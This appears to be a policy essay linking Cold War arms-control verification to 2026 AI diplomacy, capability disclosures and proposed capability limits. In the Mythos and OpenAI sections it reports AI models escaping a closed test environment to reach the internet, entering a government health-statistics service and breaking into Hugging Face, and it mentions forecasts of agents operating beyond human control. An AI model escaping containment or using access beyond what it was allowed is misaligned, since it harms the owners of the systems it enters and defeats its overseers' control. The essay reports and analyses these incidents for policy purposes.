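In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report in an appendix to their article that American officials had privately decided they could not accept such inspections either, since inspectors might learn details of American warheads. By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the 1972 agreements, the United States had dropped its demand for inspectors. It relied on satellites and other "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a country's own monitoring systems.

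Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the two governments' agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers rather than missiles.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues instead that the talks succeeded because Soviet missiles had become easy to distinguish from space rockets. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites for spacecraft as for missiles. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence distinguished the two easily, and Vaynman and Volpe attribute little of this to better satellites.

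The two explanations are compatible, since an analyst has to see a silo and also know what it is for. They also leave room for a simpler one, that the Soviet Union had less reason to refuse a limit in 1972 because it had caught up in numbers. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have left it far behind. Satellites made the 1972 agreements possible to check, but they do not alone explain why both governments wanted them.

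### Inspections that revealed less

In the 1980s the superpowers negotiated over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and were hard for satellites to follow. The United States first called for inspections at any time or place. As a deal came closer, American officials worried that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Officials nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it could have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections.

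Engineers solved part of the problem. One Soviet factory made a missile that the treaty would ban and another that it would allow, with identical first stages. American experts designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, without opening the container. The scanner could identify a banned missile while revealing very little about a permitted one.

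Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections could harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised his divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the armed forces but do little to weaken the country.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987, with inspections at a limited number of sites. It supports Coe and Vaynman's argument that the trade-off can be eased, but the argument is hard to test because they measure the trade-off by how dangerous officials thought inspections would be. A leader who already wants a treaty, as Mikhail Gorbachev did, has a reason to decide that inspections are harmless. The scanner is stronger evidence because it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless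 of what anyone wanted to believe.

An international agency can also help by reporting only whether a state is complying. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) points out that each side has to trust the agency both to find violations and to keep secrets. After the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq, a government in Saddam's position would have good reason to doubt that the agency would keep its secrets.

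Where states have accepted strong monitoring, it seems to have worked. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the strongest systems for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian missiles, and detecting nuclear tests. He finds no known major failure in any of them, although there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail, as when IAEA inspectors concentrated on the plants governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Each strong system grew out of a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones.

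### When civilian and military versions look alike

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe divide dual use into two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions of a technology. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

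When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a monitor has to look more closely to detect cheating. That closer look reveals more about other weapons and companies' trade secrets if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe tested this argument on 24 technologies, dividing some into periods as the technology changed.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, tanks, aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
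| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no deals |

Nuclear technology shows why the two properties need to be considered separately. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only people inside can be sure which it is doing. But an inspector in such a plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets but did not mention any wider danger to the country's defences.

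Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone". The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not think of a way to prove it was not one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to check compliance with a ban could expose too much.

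Bad relations between the two governments don't seem enough to explain why the first talks stalled. The talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same governments had signed an agreement on long-range missiles.

The survey is broader than most studies of arms control, but it scored each technology with the outcome already known. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and the survey counts it as support for the theory because the convention has no working verification system. That is reasonable for a theory about monitoring, but the convention still shows that states sometimes sign agreements they cannot check.

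Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and for technologies there they suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. The 2022 pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests works this way. Anyone with a good radar can see the debris from a destructive test, so nobody has to inspect a satellite. But other states learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

### Agreements with no oversight

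Most arms control has never had inspectors. At Uppsala University in 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how the members were supposed to check on one another:

- **Verified:** an independent body can confirm what states report.
- **Demonstrated:** states report on themselves, and nobody checks.
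- **Consultation:** members can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- **None:** the agreement provides no oversight.

The last group was the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. Verified agreements peaked in the 1990s, when states made 17 new ones. They made none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s.

Wan and colleagues regard the lack of oversight as a political choice that leaves agreements fragile. This is true of some agreements, such as the ban on biological weapons, but the 1922 naval treaty had no inspectors because it did not need them. Counting treaty provisions does not distinguish agreements that were impossible to check from those that anyone could check from a distance.

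They also conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman, by contrast, write that rivals can negotiate without believing that the other side will comply, as long as each thinks the other sees some benefit in a deal. The peak in the 1990s fits either view, because the end of the Cold War both improved relations and reduced the harm that a leaked military secret could do.

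### After New START

New START, one of the two verified agreements of the 2010s, expired on 5 February 2026. Under the treaty, the United States and Russia told each other how many long-range nuclear weapons they had and where, and checked these reports with satellites and inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

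For the first time in decades, no agreement limits the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits and that the United States had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China.

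China has little reason to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Such a dialogue is at most a confidence-building measure.

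Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026) looks beyond monitoring to domestic politics. It argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control more likely, because rivals become less sure what to expect from each other. An announcement from CSIS, a Washington research institute, also titled *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), describes one route to agreement in which states hedge against this uncertainty with lightly monitored limits.

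The United States and Russia could still make a lightly monitored agreement. Each can count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, as in 1972, and each accepted inspections for years without concluding that they were too dangerous. The transparency-security trade-off therefore does little to explain why New START had no successor. The two governments did not agree on whether to keep the old limits, even though they knew how to check them.

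## What followed disclosures of AI capabilities

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear risks, and Trump and Xi also talked about AI. Seven months earlier, the American company Anthropic had announced a model so good at finding ways into software that the company would not sell it to the public. This was closer to the announcement of a weapons test than to most capability disclosures, which advertise something customers can buy, because Anthropic described a danger and shared the model with only a limited group. However, several AI accidents and attacks followed within months, and they could explain the same official reactions.

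### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the company said it had found thousands of "zero-days", flaws unknown to a program's makers. About 99% were still open to attack when the model was announced, and the oldest was 27 years old. Engineers with no security training could ask the model for a way into a program and have a working one the next morning. The model also escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of what it had done.

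ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, reports Anthropic's statement that some of the model's abilities emerged from general improvements and not from deliberate training. A company that makes its models better at programming may end up with a hacking tool whether or not it wants one, whereas a government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1945 had to start a bomb program.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave members of Project Glasswing a limited version for defensive work only. ChinaTalk names eleven partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and Goldstein says the whole group includes dozens of organizations. Anthropic promised $100 million in free use, after which members would pay. The group did not include Anthropic's rival OpenAI or any Chinese company.

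The partners were supposed to fix flaws before anyone else could find them, so the project depended on a head start. In a hypothetical case where the model finds 1,000 serious flaws and the partners fix 100 a month, 400 would be left for a rival's users to find if the rival took six months to build a similar model, and 700 if it took three. Fixes also help only those who install them, and Goldstein quotes Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, as saying that power plants and water systems often go years without updates.

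Green and Long's advice on secret capabilities applies to zero-days, which lose their value once the other side learns of them. An intelligence agency would normally keep such flaws secret and use them. Anthropic deliberately gave them up by having them repaired, but did not release the model that finds them. According to a writer for the Chinese outlet GeekPark, translated by ChinaTalk, the reasoning was that only publicity about the danger would get companies to strengthen their defences, but releasing the model could cause a catastrophe.

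Project Glasswing looks a little like a supplier control, since Anthropic decided who could have a dangerous technology. But supplier controls work only if every supplier that could make the sale agrees to them, as the nuclear exporters found in 1975. Anthropic could act alone in April only because nobody else was offering anything comparable.

### How quickly OpenAI caught up

Goldstein reported in April that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. He expected attempts to contain the technology to fail, because leading AI companies usually match one another's capabilities within months and because secrets leak. As an example of a leak, he cited the 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally published on 31 March. The example is weak because that code belonged to Claude Code, a programming tool, and nobody could have rebuilt Mythos from it.

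OpenAI's accidents are better evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

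OpenAI therefore had models capable of serious break-ins two or three months after Anthropic's announcement, sooner than Goldstein's estimate suggested. This does not prove that those models equalled Mythos, because using hundreds of agents to break into one platform is a different task from finding thousands of unknown flaws.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI was imitating. It was six months behind in April, so it must have started its own work well before then. The two companies were probably developing similar models in parallel, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the hydrogen bomb. The announcement may have made OpenAI hurry, but there is no way to tell from the dates.

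### What Chinese firms and analysts said

Few Chinese commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims, according to ChinaTalk. Many Chinese programmers use Anthropic's models, although the company does not officially offer them in China and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls against the country. The GeekPark writer sympathized with Anthropic and defended its decision not to release Mythos.

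Others suspected a commercial motive. Founder Park, a sister outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Amodei telling companies that hostile countries were six months to a year behind and that Mythos would protect anyone who paid. "Collecting protection money makes money too," it wrote. Cyber Zen Heart, an influential technology account, thought Anthropic had real safety concerns but was also showing that it could charge more and choose its customers.

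Founder Park also argued that Chinese laboratories had been able to study the best American models, and to *distill* them (train a cheaper model on a better one's answers), because anyone could use them. If American companies stopped selling their best models, their rivals could no longer do this and would find it hard even to learn how those models solved problems. On this view, withholding a model slows imitation more than announcing it speeds imitation up. That is plausible for companies that rely on distillation, but withholding matters less for companies that can improve their models by themselves, if hacking ability comes from general progress.

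A security researcher who spoke anonymously to the outlet X.PIN worried more about criminals than about states. A serious attack used to require at least one expert and often months of work, and he thought AI would remove that barrier. He therefore thought it made sense to let large companies test their own defences first.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC objected to who was in the group. They made two complaints:

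- Glasswing's members could use Mythos to improve their defences while Chinese security companies had to develop the technology alone, so the gap between them would grow.
- Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same software in which Mythos had found flaws, but would learn about the flaws later and stay exposed for longer.

The second complaint is partly overstated, because programmers publish their repairs to open-source software and a Chinese hospital can install them like anyone else. But the members still knew about flaws before outsiders did, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. The IDC analysts were describing a security dilemma. Glasswing may well have been purely defensive, as Anthropic presented it, but it still left outsiders less safe relative to members.

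China reportedly also asked for access to the model and was refused. Access would have let Chinese companies check their own software, but it would also have let Chinese laboratories study the model or look for flaws in American systems. Anthropic could not have limited China to checking its own software, so refusing made sense even if the request was entirely defensive. The refusal left China to develop an equivalent itself, as the IDC analysts had said it would have to.

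ChinaTalk's collection describes no Chinese program that began because of Mythos. China already had reason to pursue such models. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The plan dates from March, a month before the Mythos announcement.

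### The DeepSeek comparison

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans by releasing R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones on mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not counting earlier research or the price of the chips. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

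The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 resembled the reaction to Sputnik in that Americans took a single impressive achievement as a sign of who was ahead overall, and overestimated their rival. American companies still had far more computing power than DeepSeek and soon released stronger models. But unlike the Soviet Union, which did not share its rocket technology, DeepSeek gave away its model and described how it had trained it, so American companies could copy whatever was useful.

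The evidence that this disclosure sped up a rival is unusually direct. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 by promising to "pull up some releases". Politicians mostly wanted to slow China down. Within days, the leaders of a House committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, but that summer it agreed to let sales resume.

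Stargate, an American plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, was not a reaction to DeepSeek's release of R1. Trump announced the plan on 21 January 2025, the day after the release, but its backers had been preparing it for months, and most Americans had not yet heard of DeepSeek.

R1 led Americans to talk about staying ahead, and hardly at all about limits that both the United States and China would accept. The United States reacted to Sputnik the same way, as one would expect from a leader that suddenly fears losing its place. Mythos suggested that an American company was well ahead, which gave Washington less reason to hurry and Beijing more reason to want a deal.

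### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the meeting made discussion of AI between the two countries more pragmatic.

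DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the American and Chinese governments easing trade restrictions in this period. The United States relaxed some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, though it kept strict controls on the most advanced ones. It was not acting as if Mythos had frightened it into denying China computing power. China suspended its own controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.

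The AI agreement of September also came out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that month, and Lonergan writes that American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during those talks. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

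| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Other measure | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

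"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government, however, kept its usual one. The two accounts of the agreement otherwise match closely, except for one preposition. The American wording would have allowed the two sides to meet in October, while the Chinese wording, repeated in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), required them to meet in November.

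Neither account explains what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what notice each side would have to give. Two months later EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted the United States to keep its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

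### Whether the November exchange took place

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting of the new dialogue would take place. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

American officials gave different impressions on 10 November. In a speech, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that there had been conversations at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce". IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him as calling the matter a work in progress. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had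 not announced a separate date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

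The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account contains no such agreement, only a general remark by Xi about human control. The two accounts could both be accurate if Xi made the remark and Bessent took it as a commitment, but then China may not think it has promised anything.

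Bessent's wording was also loose. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second, narrower phrase would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself once a human had started the operation.

Neither Bessent nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The technical conversations Rubio described may satisfy the American promise of an exchange by November, and the Chinese promise was also kept if the presidents' discussion counts. But the two governments published no testing methods, definition of an incident or procedure for a warning.

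### Why these are not arms control

Lonergan treats the September measures as confidence-building measures, which might keep tension from turning into an accidental conflict. She argues that they are not arms control because they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

Her first reason is the strongest. A lack of inspectors would not be enough to rule out arms control, because many arms control agreements have had none either. But under the dialogue, unlike the 1963 test ban, each country may go on doing everything it did before. The dialogue is closer to that year's hotline between Washington and Moscow, and Berkowitz notes that some people have called the dialogue a "red telephone".

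Such a channel could still be valuable. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have needed to know quickly whether the American government had ordered the intrusion. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other.

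But a warning helps only if the other side believes it, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. A government that sends an honest warning faces a small version of the transparency-security trade-off, because it reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of a model and roughly what the model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

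The agreement Bessent described on military decisions would go further, because requiring humans to approve major military operations limits what armed forces do. It would count as restraint if both countries changed their plans to follow it, but there is no evidence yet that either has. Outsiders would also find compliance very hard to check, because a drone looks the same from a distance whether or not a person approved its target.

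Lonergan points out that in 2021 China published a paper on the risks of military AI, and that in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks widened that principle, which both governments had accepted before DeepSeek's R1 or Mythos existed.

### Disclosure, accidents or attacks

Bessent and Xi spoke of risks in general, and the sentences on AI that the two governments published in September name no model or company. Officials may have had Mythos in mind, but the accidents at OpenAI fit the agreement better. A channel for reporting incidents is a sensible response to agents that escape from a test and break into someone else's computers, but an odd one to a company that announces a powerful model and withholds it. American officials proposed the channel two months after agents had escaped and broken into computers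 in this way.

AI was already a subject of the May summit, before either accident, so the accidents cannot explain everything. Mythos was recent news by then, but there were many other reasons to discuss AI, including the chip trade.

Attacks are another possible cause. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, though it found them faster and cheaper rather than new. This came too late to have prompted the September proposal, but it helps explain what officials said in November, when Bessent argued that American companies had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models attackers were using.

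His remark also shows how the same fear can support a race. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies could rent. The timing may instead reflect a controversy over alleged Chinese spying around Nvidia's chief executive, an allegation that China's foreign ministry called a smear. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the arguments over chips as unresolved at the summit. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to make their own chips, so the controls may also be encouraging imitation in chipmaking.

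The accidents and attacks are also demonstrations, but unlike Anthropic's announcement, they harmed or nearly harmed someone. Companies and analysts reacted to the announcement within days, and their reactions are well documented, but the link to anything the two governments did is much weaker.

The table counts a reaction as documented only if the people involved connected it to the disclosure.

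| Date | What happened | Earlier disclosure | Documented response, or only later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Trump announces Stargate | DeepSeek R1 | Only later: its backers had planned it for months |
| 27 January 2025 | Altman promises earlier OpenAI releases | DeepSeek R1 | Documented |
| Late January 2025 | House committee leaders ask for tighter chip controls | DeepSeek R1 | Documented |
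| April 2025 | US requires licences for H20 sales | DeepSeek R1 | Only later: lawmakers had cited DeepSeek, but the stated concern was Chinese supercomputers |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing | Mythos Preview | Documented, as part of the same announcement |
| April 2026 | IDC analysts warn that China is falling behind in AI security | Mythos Preview | Documented |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Mythos Preview | Only later |
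| June–July 2026 | OpenAI models break into outside systems | Mythos Preview | Only later: OpenAI was already developing such models |
| 25–26 September 2026 | US and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | Mythos Preview | Only later: the accidents at OpenAI fit better |
| 16 November 2026 | US tightens chip controls | Mythos Preview | Only later: AI-assisted attacks and the Nvidia controversy are rival explanations |
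| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Mythos Preview | Only later: it extends a principle from 2024 |

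## Which conditions for restraint AI disclosures meet

Eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, there is no evidence that the United States or China has limited its AI development. That is too short a time to conclude much, since the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima. But the historical cases suggest which conditions make a limit more likely, and frontier AI can already be judged against most of them.

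### Value, number of developers and the lead

Military value was the main obstacle to banning earlier weapons, but AI also has far more commercial value than any of them had. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, give scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and national security as reasons to keep building smarter AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The United States lost little by renouncing germ weapons, but a government that renounced frontier AI would give up medicines and tax revenue as well as hacking tools.

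Governments sometimes avoided this problem by limiting a narrow type of weapon that they could replace, such as expanding bullets. That is harder with a general-purpose model. Some of Mythos's abilities came from general improvements, so a company can't easily leave out one dangerous skill and keep the rest, though it can still restrict who uses that skill.

The number of developers is more favourable to restraint. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, wrote in March that two or perhaps three companies were consolidating as an oligopoly with the best models. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Seven governments agreed on nuclear export rules in 1975, so six companies are not too many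 to reach an agreement. But no Chinese company signed the accord, and OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's best models.

Software also spreads more easily than weapons. Even with stolen papers, the Soviet Union needed four years to copy the Nagasaki bomb. Someone who steals a finished AI model has a working copy as soon as the file transfer ends, and needs only enough chips to run it. Once a company lets the public download a model, nobody can collect and destroy the copies as they could a weapons stockpile, so a limit on AI has to take effect before a company builds or releases the model.

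The leader's small lead probably makes a bargain among the American companies less likely. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard just behind the leader prefers to race, and OpenAI was only about six months behind Anthropic in April. Outsiders also learn about the gap late. In December, Anthropic published figures that included three models from August, September and November that it had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one, so anyone judging the company by its products would have underestimated it.

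### Shared harm, a clear line and checking

Of the conditions for restraint, frontier AI comes closest to meeting that of shared harm. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no company has solved alignment (making models act as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Dean Ball, another OpenAI official, described agents that might one day operate beyond human control, earning money and buying their own computing power. Such agents would threaten their makers' country as well as its rivals.

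Most of this harm is still a forecast, whereas researchers in the 1950s could measure fallout in children's teeth. But the 1963 test ban also depended on states having another way to test, and AI companies have a rough equivalent: they can test a dangerous model on computers cut off from the internet and still learn much of what they want to know. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House Accord includes protections against unintended access to systems. A binding rule on containment would resemble the 1963 treaty because it would limit how companies test but leave them free to build better models, so it may be the easiest AI limit to agree on.

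AI has no limit as obvious as "no gas". Its capabilities increase gradually, and no leading company would accept a total ban, so negotiators would have to agree on a capability threshold or a list of forbidden uses.

Checking compliance would be difficult too. Vaynman and Volpe put AI among the dual-use technologies for which states almost never reach agreements, and the transparency-security trade-off applies to companies' trade secrets as well as military secrets. In a recent study for Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up AI research, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two. Salvaggio reports that, according to METR, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for this estimate because it might help other companies.

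Companies should find restraint easier than states do in one respect, because they have a government above them. The American government could order inspections of OpenAI and Anthropic and punish either for cheating. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments, though these include independent audits. American law also can't bind Chinese companies in China, so it could slow the race between American companies without slowing the race with China.

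### Five ways to disclose a capability

A developer can influence some of these conditions by how it discloses what a model can do.

| Way of disclosing | What an imitator learns | What a negotiator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | That the capability is possible, and roughly how far ahead the leader is | Common facts to discuss, if rivals believe them |
| Publishing results but withholding access | The same, but it has no model to study or distill | A warning and some time, but no way to check the claim |
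| Briefing governments privately | Little, unless someone leaks | Better-informed officials, but only on one side |
| Sharing defensive benefits with rivals | Which flaws the model found, and hints about how | Something to offer and later withdraw |
| Testing by outside bodies | Little beyond the published findings | Claims that others have more reason to believe |

Publishing results has at least prompted another company to do the same. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published on 22 November, gave internal scores for how well OpenAI's successive models predict text. Pachocki admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's scores, and said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan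 2026) that he was "responding in kind". The exchange was a confidence-building measure, since each company gave up only information.

It also gave imitators a useful hint. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores for predicting text hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. A company that had lost faith in this part of training now has a reason to spend more on it. As with the Smyth Report, knowing which approach works may be valuable even without technical details.

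Private briefings reveal less to imitators, but they can't reassure a rival government, which would hear only what the briefed government chose to pass on. They are more useful for preparing a negotiating position.

Sharing defensive benefits is the only method in the table that gives a laggard something in return for holding back. An American company could send Chinese software makers patches for the flaws its model finds without sharing the model itself. Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders, and patches are most useful during it. But they would also fix flaws that American intelligence agencies might want to exploit, so the US government might object.

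Outside testing offers the best balance if rivals trust the tester. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust METR, which works closely with the American industry it monitors and whose recent report Anthropic commissioned. They might trust a joint body more, but both governments would have to trust it to keep their secrets.

### The proposals for capability limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a step towards limits. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining* it learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning* it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. His measure covers only pretraining. It takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and averages over *N* tokens:

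log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As an example of a suitable milestone, he gave a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, proposing that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

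Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because a company could endorse the whole proposal without changing its plans. However, Baruch's and Gromyko's proposals were much more specific and still failed.

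Kaplan welcomed the effort and shared its aim of keeping AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he objected to relying on pretraining scores, partly because they don't reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from his article as they appear in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

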